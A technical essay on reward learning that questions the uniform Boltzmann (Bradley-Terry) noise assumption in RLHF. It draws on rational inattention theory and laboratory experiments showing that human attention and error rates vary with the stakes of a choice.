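# Reward learning when human attention depends on the stakes: errors of the uniform Boltzmann noise assumption

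## The Boltzmann choice model and what it assumes about attention

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from what they choose. It produces a reward function, which assigns a number to every possible behaviour of a system, and later training pushes the system towards behaviour with high numbers. Engineers use it when nobody can write the reward down by hand, for instance to capture what makes one chatbot answer better than another. People make mistakes when they choose, so every reward learning method includes a model of human error. In the usual model, the chance of an error depends only on how much better one option is than the other.

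A rater comparing chatbot replies might first see two replies to a user who typed "hello". The replies look alike and the choice matters little, so she clicks the one on the left after two seconds. Her next task shows two answers to a user who asks whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood thinner. She reads both to the end, looks up the interaction, and picks the answer that warns him. Both clicks enter the dataset in the same format, and standard training applies the same formula to each.

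### How choices become rewards

The choices come in two main forms. In a demonstration, a person carries out the task herself, and the learner looks for a reward function that would explain her behavior. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. In a pairwise comparison, the person sees two finished outputs and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn raw language models into assistants, usually uses comparisons.

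Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put both forms into one formula. A person faces a set of options, option c has reward r(c), and she picks c with probability

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. This is the Boltzmann model. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit she picks the best option every time, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains.

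The choice set in a comparison is two options that everyone can see, whereas in a demonstration it is every course of action the person could have taken, which nobody lists in full. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal carries no information about the value of reaching it. A demonstration does, because the alternatives include paths that never reach the goal. However, the learner has to guess what the alternatives were, and may guess wrong.

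With two options, A and B, the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here Δ = r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. The log odds of choosing A over B are ℓ = log[P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = βΔ, so in this model the probability of human error in a comparison depends only on the product βΔ.

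Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this up to neural networks. Their contractors compared video clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds over the average query. The paper likens the learned reward to the Elo rating in chess, where a difference in points predicts how often one player beats another. Five years later OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied the same idea to text. A neural network computes an estimated reward r̂ for each response, and training minimises the logistic loss:

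loss = −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected))

To see what this does, suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time, and let g be the estimated gap. The average loss is −0.73 log σ(g) − 0.27 log σ(−g). Its slope with respect to g is σ(g) − 0.73, so the minimum lies where σ(g) = 0.73, which means g = log(0.73/0.27), or very nearly 1. If β really is 1, the reward gap is about 1. Other values of β give other gaps from the same data:

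| Share choosing A | Log odds ℓ | Gap if β = 0.5 | Gap if β = 1 | Gap if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

Real datasets seldom have enough labels on any one pair to estimate a share like 73%, so the learner pools similar pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) makes this explicit for a reward that is a weighted sum of features, where the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences in features between the two responses. Pooling makes sparse data usable, but it also means that a comparison the labeler skimmed and one they studied can both affect the same weight.

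Papers do report agreement rates, but these are easy to misread. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is a different quantity from the 73% above. Two raters who each choose A with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If all pairs were alike and there were no ties, 72.6% agreement would imply p of about 84% and a log odds of about 1.6. But agreement would also average 72.5% if raters agreed on 95% of the serious half of the dataset and chose at random on the rest, so the overall rate cannot distinguish the two cases.

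### Choices reveal only β times the reward

Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged, so no number of choices can distinguish the two cases. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that estimating β requires a calibration reward whose true values the researcher already knows. Without one, researchers commonly omit β from the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. The learned reward is then the true reward multiplied by an unknown β.

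The zero point is just as arbitrary. Adding a constant to the reward of every response doesn't change the gap between any two. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because RLHF raters normally compare responses to the same prompt. Developers fix the zero point by convention. Christiano and colleagues normalized their rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation, and the InstructGPT team shifted theirs so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average.

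None of this does much harm as long as β is the same everywhere. Every learned gap is then too large or too small by the same factor, so the ranking and the ratios between gaps stay correct. The developer can also correct for this factor in training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard formulation, in which ideal training multiplies the odds of response A against response B by exp(t × gap), where t is a strength the developer sets. (Papers often write β for this strength or for the penalty that controls it, but that β is unrelated to human rationality.) If all the gaps are twice as large as they should be, the developer can halve t and get the same system.

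Suppose instead that β is 2 for some comparisons and 0.5 for others. A true gap of 1 then appears as a gap of 2 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. At t = 1, training multiplies the odds by 7.4 and 1.6 respectively, and no single value of t corrects both.

### What uniform noise rules out

A more general model gives each comparison i its own coefficient and its own constant:

ℓᵢ = βᵢΔᵢ + ηᵢ

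The constant η, the default term, captures everything that affects the choice other than the actual reward gap, such as a prior expectation about which option will be better, the order on the screen, or a striking turn of phrase. Rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of learning more against the effort it takes, leads to log odds of this form. The standard model replaces all the βᵢ with a single β, which is the uniform noise assumption, and sets every ηᵢ to zero. It therefore predicts the same error rate for any two pairs with the same reward gap, whatever their subject, and a 50–50 split between equally good options.

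In one derivation of the Boltzmann model, described by Kaufmann and colleagues, the person perceives each option's value with a random disturbance added and chooses the option that looks best. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities take the Boltzmann form, and a higher β is equivalent to smaller disturbances. Assuming uniform noise therefore means assuming that the disturbances are as large for the drug advice as for the greetings, even though the rater spent two seconds on the greetings and several minutes on the drug advice.

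Using a different curve does not help, because the probability still depends only on the gap. This is true of the Thurstone model, which replaces Gumbel noise with normal noise, and of the linear version that theorists also use. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make some errors however large the gap. This caps the predicted share for the better clip at 95%. If raters choose the better clip 73% of the time, the inferred gap rises from 1 to about 1.13. But the 10% is the same for every query, which assumes that raters are equally careless on trivial and important ones.

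Another justification for the Boltzmann model is hard to reconcile with a single β. Jeon and colleagues derive the model for a person who accepts an average reward within some slack ε of the best available. Of the distributions that meet this condition, the Boltzmann distribution assumes the least about her beyond it. A larger slack means a lower β. But the derivation treats each choice set separately, so a person with a constant slack would have a β that varies with the gap in reward between her options. If her slack is 0.27 and the gap between two options is 1, she can be wrong 27% of the time, which gives β = 1. If the gap is 4, she can be wrong only 6.75% of the time, which gives a β of about 0.66.

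The third justification for the Boltzmann model in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) is that it can describe an agent who must spend energy to find out which option is best. This bears directly on the rater, because if β reflects her effort, it is unclear why she should spend the same effort on every choice.

Even so, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the Boltzmann model a useful approximation that often works well. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that a Boltzmann model with a fitted β can stand in for many known systematic biases, and that setting β too high is especially damaging. This is good evidence for estimating β, but it doesn't show whether one estimate works for every comparison in a dataset.

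### Stakes and the reward gap

The rater studied the drug answers because the question looked as if it mattered. She could not have known before reading them that one was much better. The stakes, s, are how much a person expects the choice to matter before studying it. The reward gap, Δ, is how much the two options actually differ.

The size of the gap doesn't always match the stakes. If both drug answers give the same correct warning in different words, the stakes are high but the gap is close to zero. The gap can also be large when the stakes looked low, as when a user asks for a birthday poem and the rater skims two cheerful drafts, one of which has a cruel joke in its last verse.

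Raters can often judge stakes from the prompt alone. For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, OpenAI instructed labelers to favour a much more helpful output over a slightly more truthful or harmless one, unless the task seemed to fall in a "high stakes domain" such as medical or legal advice. A labeler can mostly tell whether a task is in such a domain before reading either output. But the instruction concerns how to weigh helpfulness against truth and harm, and does not show that labelers read the medical answers more carefully.

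If errors fell faster with Δ than the logistic curve allows, a different curve would fix the model, since error would still be a function of the gap. But if attention follows s, no curve in Δ alone can fix it, because the error rate at a given gap also depends on s. Suppose the drug answers differ by 0.2 and the rater's β for them is 2, while the poems differ by 0.8 and her β for them is 0.5. The log odds are 0.4 for both pairs, so she picks the better option about 60% of the time in each. A learner with β fixed at 1 would infer a gap of 0.4 for both pairs, even though the true gap between the poems is four times the gap between the drug answers.

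### The assumption in current RLHF

Bradley-Terry is still the default. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the basis of the most common reward-model objective, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as a transformer with a pairwise Bradley-Terry loss. Much training on mathematics and code now uses reinforcement learning with automatic checks, but *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) finds that Bradley-Terry is the most commonly adopted model for tasks that no program can grade. Some of the labels now come from prompted language models, and a theory of human attention doesn't directly apply to those.

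β is easy to overlook in this work, because the usual loss does not contain it. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, spell out what the omission implies: a fixed constant that reflects an assumption of equally reliable annotators. They are among the researchers who let β vary, in their case with the likelihood that a label reflects a cognitive bias. Research on richer settings often keeps the constant. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, and in its Boltzmann version the person's estimate of the reward improves over time while β stays put. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, which seems right, and which raises the question of how it fails when attention varies.

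The uniform Boltzmann model can lead the learner to get the scale of rewards wrong or to infer a preference that doesn't exist. Suppose the better greeting and the better drug answer each lead by a true gap of 1, and the rater's β is 0.5 when she skims greetings and 2 when she studies drug answers. She then picks the better greeting 62% of the time and the better drug answer 88% of the time, so a learner that assumes β = 1 records gaps of 0.5 and 2. Now suppose two greetings are equally good, but she chooses the more confident-sounding one 60% of the time because confident replies are usually better. The same learner records a gap of 0.4 in favour of confidence. Randomizing which reply appears on the left would cancel a habit of clicking on the left, but it wouldn't remove this bias, because the reply sounds equally confident on either side. Ten times as many labels from the same rater would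 narrow the error bars around 0.4 without bringing the estimate closer to the true gap of zero.

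## Deriving choice probabilities when attention is costly

A rater who skims two greetings but studies two answers about a drug may be dividing her effort sensibly. Rational inattention theory works out how much effort a sensible person would make, weighing it against the benefit of choosing better. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) solves this problem for a choice among a finite list of options and derives a generalized Boltzmann model. This result undermines the uniform noise assumption less than one might expect, because a person in the model can study important choices much harder than trivial ones and still produce data that fit a single β perfectly.

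### The rater's problem

Option i has a payoff vᵢ, which for now is its reward. The rater doesn't know the payoffs at the start, but she has a prior, which is a probability distribution over the whole list of payoffs. For two answers about drugs, her prior might put most of its weight on cases where one answer is much better, without favouring either. For two greetings, it might put most of its weight on near-ties.

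She then chooses a signal, which is a rule that links what she observes to the true payoffs, with noise wherever she likes. For example, she could check one claim in answer A and ignore the rest, or skim both answers for signs of problems. Matějka and McKay let her choose any signal, so the pattern of her errors follows from the model instead of being assumed. After seeing the signal, she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the option with the highest expected payoff.

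If she gives probability pₖ to possibility k, her uncertainty is the entropy −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is log 2 when there are two equally likely possibilities and zero when she is sure. The mutual information between the signal and the payoffs is the amount by which she expects the signal to reduce this entropy, and each unit of it lowers her net payoff by λ. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Matějka and McKay motivate this measure with a person who asks yes-or-no questions, each of which lowers her net payoff by the same amount. The number of questions she should expect to need is proportional to the reduction in entropy.

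The rater maximizes her expected payoff minus λ times the mutual information. Searching through every possible signal sounds hopeless, but she never gains by paying to distinguish two situations in which she would pick the same option anyway. Her best signal therefore amounts to a recommendation to pick a particular option. That leaves only P(i|v) to choose, the probability of picking option i when the payoffs are v. Let P0(i) be the average of P(i|v) over her prior. The mutual information is then the average of

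Σᵢ P(i|v) log[P(i|v) / P0(i)]

so she pays only to the extent that her choices vary with the actual payoffs.

### The solution

Suppose she raises P(i|v) slightly for one particular list of payoffs. She gains vᵢ per unit of probability and pays an extra λ log[P(i|v)/P0(i)] in information costs. At the optimum, the gain minus the cost must be the same for every option she ever picks, since otherwise she could do better by moving some probability from one option to another. Setting these differences equal and making the probabilities add up to 1 gives

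P(i|v) = P0(i) exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P0(j) exp(vⱼ/λ)

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ, except that each option carries a weight equal to how often she picks it on average. For two options, dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

ℓ = log[P0(A)/P0(B)] + Δ/λ = η + βΔ

The default term η is therefore the log odds of her average choice. It is the same for every pair she approaches with the same prior and λ, whatever the two responses contain.

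P0 is the average of the choice probabilities P(i|v) over the prior. Those probabilities depend on P0, so P0 can't be set freely. Matějka and McKay show that the correct P0 maximizes the prior average of λ log Σⱼ P0(j) exp(vⱼ/λ). One can find it by guessing a P0, computing P(i|v) for every possible v, averaging the results over the prior to get a new P0, and repeating until P0 stops changing.

As λ approaches zero, P0(A) approaches the prior probability that A is better. As λ rises, she relies more on the prior, and eventually she takes the option with the higher expected payoff without looking. The maximization implies that, with two options, she always picks A without looking if the average of exp(−Δ/λ) over her prior is at most 1.

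This condition explains why people might rely on their expectations when little is at stake. Suppose A is slightly better on average but could be worse. If every possible gap shrinks towards zero, the average approaches 1 − (average Δ)/λ, which is below 1, so the rater doesn't look. If every gap grows, the cases where A is worse come to dominate the average, and she looks. A rater who expects one option to be better therefore stops looking once the stakes are low enough. Her click then depends only on that expectation, so it carries no information about which option is actually better.

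Matějka and McKay's supplementary material (2014) analyzes a choice between a known payoff and an uncertain one that may be good or bad. The chooser takes the uncertain option without examining it if it is likely enough to be good, and rejects it without examining it if it is likely enough to be bad. She gathers information only when the probability falls between these two thresholds. The main paper also proves that making an option look better in the prior never lowers its P0. This change can make the option more likely to be chosen even when its actual payoff is no higher than before.

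Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, adds a cost of finding out what the options are. In that model, the default odds depend on how common or prominent each characteristic is, as well as on beliefs about quality.

### When the options look alike beforehand

Suppose swapping the labels A and B would leave the rater's prior unchanged. Economists call such options exchangeable. P0 is then one half for each, η is zero, and

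P(A over B) = σ(Δ/λ)

This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. It holds for every exchangeable prior, as long as the two payoffs can differ.

β stays the same even though the rater learns more when the stakes rise. Take λ = 1, and suppose she knows that one option is better by 1 but not which one. She acquires 0.16 bits of information and picks the better option 73% of the time. If the difference is 4, she acquires 0.87 bits and picks the better option 98% of the time. Her log odds of picking the better option rise from 1 to 4, in proportion to the difference, so β is 1 in both cases. Because the logistic curve already accounts for the extra attention, evidence that people study important choices more carefully is not, by itself, evidence against uniform noise.

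Given the actual gap, her expectations don't affect her error rate either. If the gap in a class of comparisons is usually 4 but occasionally 1, she errs on 27% of the pairs with a gap of 1, exactly as she would if every gap in the class were 1. The high stakes of the other pairs don't make her more careful on these, because she designs her signal to be more precise where a mistake would matter more.

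The assumption that a rater has complete freedom over signals is the step most open to doubt when the options are pieces of text. A rater who has decided to read both drug answers to the end can't go back and read them less carefully if they turn out to be nearly equal. Her care depends on what she expected before reading, and the assumption removes that dependence.

Within the model, the uniform noise assumption can still fail if the prior, which acts through η, favours one option, if λ differs between choices, or if the cost of information takes another form. The value of λ could differ because a pharmacist can check a drug interaction with less effort than a layperson, and anyone can check a greeting more easily still. Serious questions are often harder to check, which would make λ higher and β lower on the comparisons that matter most.

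Raising a rater's motivation has the same effect as lowering λ. Matějka and McKay show that multiplying every payoff by c leads to the same choices as dividing λ by c. So if each unit of reward is worth m units of payoff to the rater, β becomes m/λ. A bonus scheme that tripled m would triple β, even though the responses and their rewards stayed the same.

This gives a concrete meaning to the fact that choices reveal only β times the reward. If the log odds of choices between drug answers are twice what the learner expected, the reward gaps may be twice as large, or the answers may take half as much effort to check.

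### Fixed capacity and fixed costs of looking

The marginal cost of information needn't be constant. Matějka and McKay point out that their formula still holds if the total cost is some other function of mutual information, with λ replaced by the marginal cost at the amount she acquires. If marginal cost increases with that amount, higher stakes lead her to acquire more information at a higher marginal cost, so β falls. If it decreases, higher stakes raise β instead.

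In the economist Christopher Sims's original version of rational inattention, information costs nothing up to a limit and is unavailable beyond it. As *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) describes the hypothesis, the person receives the most valuable signal among those with no greater information content. Multiplying every payoff by c doesn't change which signals are within the limit or which of them is best, so her choices stay the same. The payoff gap grows by a factor of c but the log odds of her choices don't change, so the measured β falls as 1/c. With a limit of 0.16 bits, she is right 73% of the time whether the known size of the gap is 1 or 4, and β drops from 1 to 0.25.

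This rater is still exactly Boltzmann within a class of comparisons whose gaps vary, provided the options look alike to her before she examines them. Her λ is the shadow cost of her capacity limit, or how much she would gain from a little more capacity. The uniform noise assumption fails only between classes. Surprisingly, she makes more errors in the high-stakes class at the same actual gap, because the gaps there are generally larger and she spends her limited capacity on them.

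The result depends on whether the limit on attention applies to each choice or to a whole session. A rater who can move attention between comparisons does best when another unit of information would be worth the same in each. The whole session then has one shadow cost and one β, for greetings and drug answers alike. A strict limit per choice is implausible when a rater can keep reading the text, but a short time limit on each task would come close to it.

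Now suppose that a rater can look, at a fixed cost k, and learn which option is better, or can flip a coin without looking. If the payoffs differ by Δ, the coin gives her their midpoint on average, while looking gives her the better option, which is Δ/2 higher. A rater who expects a gap Δ therefore looks only if Δ/2 exceeds k, and her accuracy jumps from 50% to 100% at Δ = 2k.

The table compares the three cost functions for a rater who knows the size of the gap but not its direction. It uses λ = 1, a capacity of 0.16 bits and a fixed cost of 0.75.

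| Gap | Constant price: accuracy | β | Fixed capacity: accuracy | β | Fixed cost: accuracy | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1 | 73% | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 1 | 73% | 0.5 | 100% | infinite |
| 4 | 98% | 1 | 73% | 0.25 | 100% | infinite |

When she doesn't know the size of the gap in advance, she decides whether to look based on the size she expects, s, and looks when s/2 exceeds k. Suppose two pairs both have an actual gap of 1, but the first comes from a class where she expects gaps of 4 and the second from a class where she expects gaps of 1. With k = 0.75, she looks at the first pair and always chooses correctly, but she doesn't look at the second and chooses at random.

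Nobody is infallible after reading, so the infinite β is an artefact. A more plausible rater has a fixed cost to start reading and then a cost of λ for each unit of information. If λ = 1 and she knows the size of the gap, Δ, the value of reading after the per-unit cost but before the fixed cost is log cosh(Δ/2), which is 0.12 for a gap of 1 and 1.33 for a gap of 4. With any fixed cost between those two values, she chooses at random on the small gap and follows the ordinary Boltzmann curve on the large one, with 98% accuracy. If the fixed cost also varies with her mood or tiredness, her average accuracy rises smoothly with the stakes instead of jumping, and her pooled data could easily be mistaken for a logistic curve.

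### Costs that change only the shape of the curve

Some alternatives to mutual information are much easier to handle. *Modeling information acquisition* (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2025) extends the theorem to a broad class of information costs. One tractable group in that class, called Csiszár information, replaces the logarithmic formula with another convex function φ. When the decision problem is symmetric, the resulting choices match additive perturbed utility, a known family of models that includes the Boltzmann model. The probabilities still depend only on the actual payoffs, not on expectations.

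For instance, the quadratic function φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2 leads to P(A over B) = 1/2 + Δ/4, a straight line that reaches certainty at a gap of 2. Fitting a logistic curve to this rater's choices would distort the estimated gaps, but the developer could fix this by fitting a straight line instead. Changing the curve would not fix the estimates for the rater who uses the expected gap to decide whether to look.

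Bloedel and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that mutual information describes real people well. They cite evidence from perceptual experiments that subjects often respond less to incentives than it predicts. Mutual information also treats states of the world as mattering only through their payoffs. If the payoffs and prior probabilities were the same, it would take a rater no more effort to notice that two drug answers differ by one digit in a dose than to notice that they differ in every sentence. Bloedel and colleagues propose an alternative, Nested Shannon entropy, which lets an analyst group similar states and make them harder to tell apart. In a comparison dataset, this could make β lower for pairs that differ subtly, even when the difference matters a great deal.

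### Demonstrations and other large choice sets

The exchangeable case is a reasonable starting point when a rater is comparing two responses they have not yet read. It is much less plausible for a demonstration, where the options are all the courses of action open to a person. Someone walking to a door, for example, doesn't begin with the same expectations about every path through the room.

Duplicate options in large choice sets also cause problems for the Boltzmann model. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection, which Matějka and McKay explain with a traveller who is indifferent between a bus and a train and picks each half the time. Adding a second bus that differs only in colour should leave the train's share at a half, but the Boltzmann model cuts it to a third. In Matějka and McKay's model it stays at a half, because a traveller who knows in advance that the buses are equally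 good treats them as one option. The same problem would arise for a robot that learns from paths across a room. The Boltzmann formula would count a hundred nearly identical paths to the left of a rug as a hundred options, while an inattentive person who knew they were equivalent would treat them roughly as one.

Costly attention can also lead a person never to choose an option. Matějka and McKay consider a train that always pays 1/2 and two buses that each pay 1 if fast and 0 if slow, with equal probability, so that all three have the same expected payoff. If exactly one bus is fast on every trip, the traveller puts all her effort into finding out which one, and never takes the train. In their example with λ = 0.4, she never takes the train even when there is some chance that both buses are slow. A reward learner observing her choices might infer that she dislikes trains.

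Adding an option can even make an existing one more popular. Suppose a traveller always takes a safe option because investigating a risky one isn't worth the cost. If a third option appears whose payoff could be very high or very low, she now has good reason to investigate, and what she learns may sometimes favour the risky option she used to ignore. No random utility model can produce this behaviour. (Random utility is the general name for models that explain errors by random disturbances to the options' values, as in the Gumbel derivation of the Boltzmann model.)

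### What choices reveal about the cost of attention

Random utility and rational inattention explain errors very differently, because a person has some control over the noise in her choices only under rational inattention. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) shows that choice data often can't distinguish the two explanations.

Fosgerau and colleagues start from any random utility model in which the disturbances don't depend on the payoffs. The expected value of the option that looks best is a function of the payoffs, and its slope with respect to each payoff is the probability of choosing that option. The convex conjugate, a standard transformation from convex analysis, converts this function into a generalized entropy. Independent Gumbel disturbances give Shannon entropy, which Matějka and McKay's model uses, and other disturbances give other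 entropies. Fosgerau and colleagues then define an inattentive person's attention cost as the expected reduction in this generalized entropy. Her choice probabilities are the same as those in the random utility model once a constant is added to each option's payoff. With Shannon entropy and λ = 1, the constant for option i is log P0(i), so the difference between two options' constants is the default term η.

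In the version published in 2020, Fosgerau and colleagues state more precisely that the equivalence holds for one given prior. Within a single class of comparisons, then, a good fit to the Boltzmann model doesn't show that the rater was fully informed. She may have been choosing her attention optimally even if her choices fit some other curve well, such as the one produced by normally distributed noise. The utilities that a researcher recovers also mix true payoffs with default terms, in proportions that can't be determined from the fit.

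One of their examples shows that the default can differ between options even when the prior is the same for all of them. Five options have values drawn independently from the same distribution. Three form one group and two form another, and learning about one option makes it easier to learn about the others in its group. Under Shannon entropy, the person picks each option 20% of the time on average. With the grouped cost, she picks each option in the larger group 22% of the time and each option in the smaller group 17%. This can't happen with two options that are symmetric in both the prior and the cost.

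Bloedel and colleagues object that some of the costs in this equivalence are not really costs of acquiring information, because they need not be Blackwell monotone, so a signal could cost less than a garbled copy of itself. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) calls Blackwell monotonicity the standard consistency requirement for information measures in economics, so the objection has some force against the general theorem, but it matters little for pairwise comparisons. Suppose two options look alike beforehand and a random utility model gives P(A over B) = F(Δ), where F is a smooth, symmetric curve. A Csiszár cost whose function φ has slope F⁻¹(t/2)/2 at each t between 0 and 2 gives exactly the same probabilities, and Csiszár costs are Blackwell monotone.

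To learn more about the cost, a researcher has to change the stakes or the prior. Suppose raters in one class of comparisons pick the better option 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and 88% of the time at a gap of 2. Fixed Gumbel noise, a constant unit cost of information and a fixed capacity would each explain this. If the researcher then doubled every gap in the class and told the raters, those with a fixed capacity would be right 73% of the time at a gap of 2 and 88% at a gap of 4. Those with fixed noise or a constant unit cost would be right 88% and 98% of the time. To separate those two, the researcher would have to make one option look better in advance without changing either payoff. Fixed noise around the true payoffs predicts no change in the choices, while raters with a constant unit cost would shift towards the option that looked better.

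## Checking whether people attend more when more is at stake

People attend more when more is at stake, but in most experiments they respond much less than the Shannon model, the standard model of costly information, predicts. The model predicts that the log odds of a correct answer rise in proportion to the payoff. If people's capacity for attention were fixed, the log odds wouldn't rise at all. Experiments can test which prediction is closer by varying the pay for a correct answer.

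### Pay and accuracy in the laboratory

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed 52 students screens of 100 red and blue balls and asked whether 49 or 51 were red. The two answers were equally likely. If a question was later chosen for payment, a correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, each worth a 1% chance of winning $40. Paying in chances avoids guessing how much more a person values $40 than $20. Each student answered 50 questions at each reward, in blocks, so they knew the stakes before they looked. There was no time limit, and finishing early didn't let students leave sooner. Students could count the balls if they cared enough, but very few did.

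*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the results by reward, so we can calculate β at each reward level. The Shannon predictions below use the λ that matches the students' accuracy at 5 points.

| Points for a correct answer | Accuracy | Log odds | Shannon prediction | β per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.8% | 0.70 | 66.8% | 0.140 |
| 40 | 71.2% | 0.90 | 99.6% | 0.023 |
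| 70 | 72.1% | 0.95 | 99.99% | 0.014 |
| 95 | 75.3% | 1.11 | over 99.99% | 0.012 |

The reward grew by a factor of 19, while the log odds grew by a factor of 1.6. Although the students attended more, β fell to about a twelfth of its starting value. A learner that assumed a single β would infer that the 95-point questions mattered 1.6 times as much as the 5-point questions.

Some of this slow response could come from pooling different students. If a third of them always counted the balls and the rest always guessed, average accuracy would be 67% at every reward. But individuals also respond slowly. Dean and Neligh compared the same student's accuracy at two rewards 221 times. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the Shannon model predicts in 66 of these comparisons, and significantly faster in only 8. A cost that rises with roughly the fourth power of mutual information fitted the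 pooled data far better than a constant cost per unit of information, and it implies that β falls as the stakes rise.

The broader theory of rational inattention fits students' choices better. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) introduced a test of whether any cost of information could explain a person's choices. In the ball-counting task, students pass if they make sensible use of what they learn and don't become less accurate as the reward rises. Dean and Neligh found no significant violation of either condition in 81% of students. The test is easy to pass, though, because a student who guesses whatever the reward would pass it.

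The fixed-capacity model, which predicts the same accuracy at every reward, does worse. Caplin and colleagues rejected it for the ball-counting data and for two of the four other tasks they reanalyzed. In one, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged whether a display held more seven-sided or nine-sided shapes. A correct answer earned between 1 and 32 points towards a $10 prize. Accuracy rose from 63% at 1 point to 68% at 32 points. Most of the gain came in the easier versions, with accuracy rising from 72% to 80% when one kind of shape outnumbered the other by six, but only from 58% to 59% when the difference was a single shape.

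The clearest contrast comes from an experiment in which 81 people did two tasks for the same range of rewards. In one they said how many dots were on a screen, from 38 to 42, and in the other they said whether an angle measured 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees. The figures in Caplin and colleagues imply that accuracy on the dots rose from about 48% in the lowest quarter of rewards to 71% in the highest. Accuracy on the angles stayed between 44% and 46%, probably because people can recount dots but can't measure an angle by looking at it for longer.

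Extra effort probably improves accuracy more in some chatbot comparisons than in others. A rater can look up a drug interaction, so effort should make her more accurate there, but it may help much less when she judges which of two poems is more moving. Even for the same rater, β could therefore rise with the stakes in some subjects and barely change in others.

### Raising the stakes without changing the gap

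In all of these tasks, the reward for being right determines both the stakes and the payoff gap, so the results can't show whether errors depend on the stakes when the gap is held fixed. Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments comes closer to testing this. It is based on Matějka and McKay's idea that adding a new option can make an old one more popular by giving people a reason to pay attention.

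The 28 students in this experiment again saw either 49 or 51 red balls. They could take a safe option worth 50 points or a risky one worth 52 or 55 points if there were 51 red balls and only 30 or 40 if there were 49. Counting the balls could gain them at most 5 points over the safe option. When there were 51 red balls, they chose the risky option 28% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51, so counting could now gain the students 50 points over the safe option. When there were 51 red balls, the students chose the risky option 56% of the time, although its advantage over the safe option had not changed.

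The odds of choosing the risky option over the safe one rose from about 0.4 to at least 1.25 when another option was added. A Boltzmann model with a single β doesn't allow an added option to change the odds between two others, so the rise is direct evidence against uniform noise. In Matějka and McKay's formula, the change comes through the default term, because a student who plans to look expects to choose the risky option more often. Only seven students were tested on each version of the payoffs, and the rise was significant overall but not in every version.

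Dean and Neligh also tested the effect of expectations by telling 54 students how likely each of two states was. A correct answer was worth $10. As the probability of the likelier state rose from 50% to 85%, students named it more often, both when it was wrong (from 29% of the time to 51%) and when it was right (from 77% to 91%). Solving ℓ = η + βΔ for the two states gives a default term, η, that rises from 0.16 to 1.18. The part of the log odds that depends on the true payoffs, βΔ, stays between 1.05 and 1.30 in size. This is roughly what Matějka and McKay's formula implies, because in it expectations change η but not β.

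But the students didn't stop looking as readily as the theory predicts. Dean and Neligh used each student's choices at even odds to work out how lopsided the odds would have to be before looking was no longer worthwhile. Of the students who faced odds past that point, only about 30% always chose the more likely answer. A rater who expects one response to be better may likewise still pay some attention to the other.

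### When more effort doesn't help

The prizes in these experiments were small, and people might do better when more money is at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, recruited 1,236 college students in Nairobi and offered some of them a bonus of up to $1.30 and others up to $130, more than a typical student's monthly income. The tasks were standard puzzles that people often get wrong. One puzzle supposes that 1% of women have breast cancer, and that a test detects 80% of cancers but also comes back positive for 9.6% of women without it. The students had to say how likely a woman with a positive test is to have cancer. The answer is about 7.8%, and most people guess far too high.

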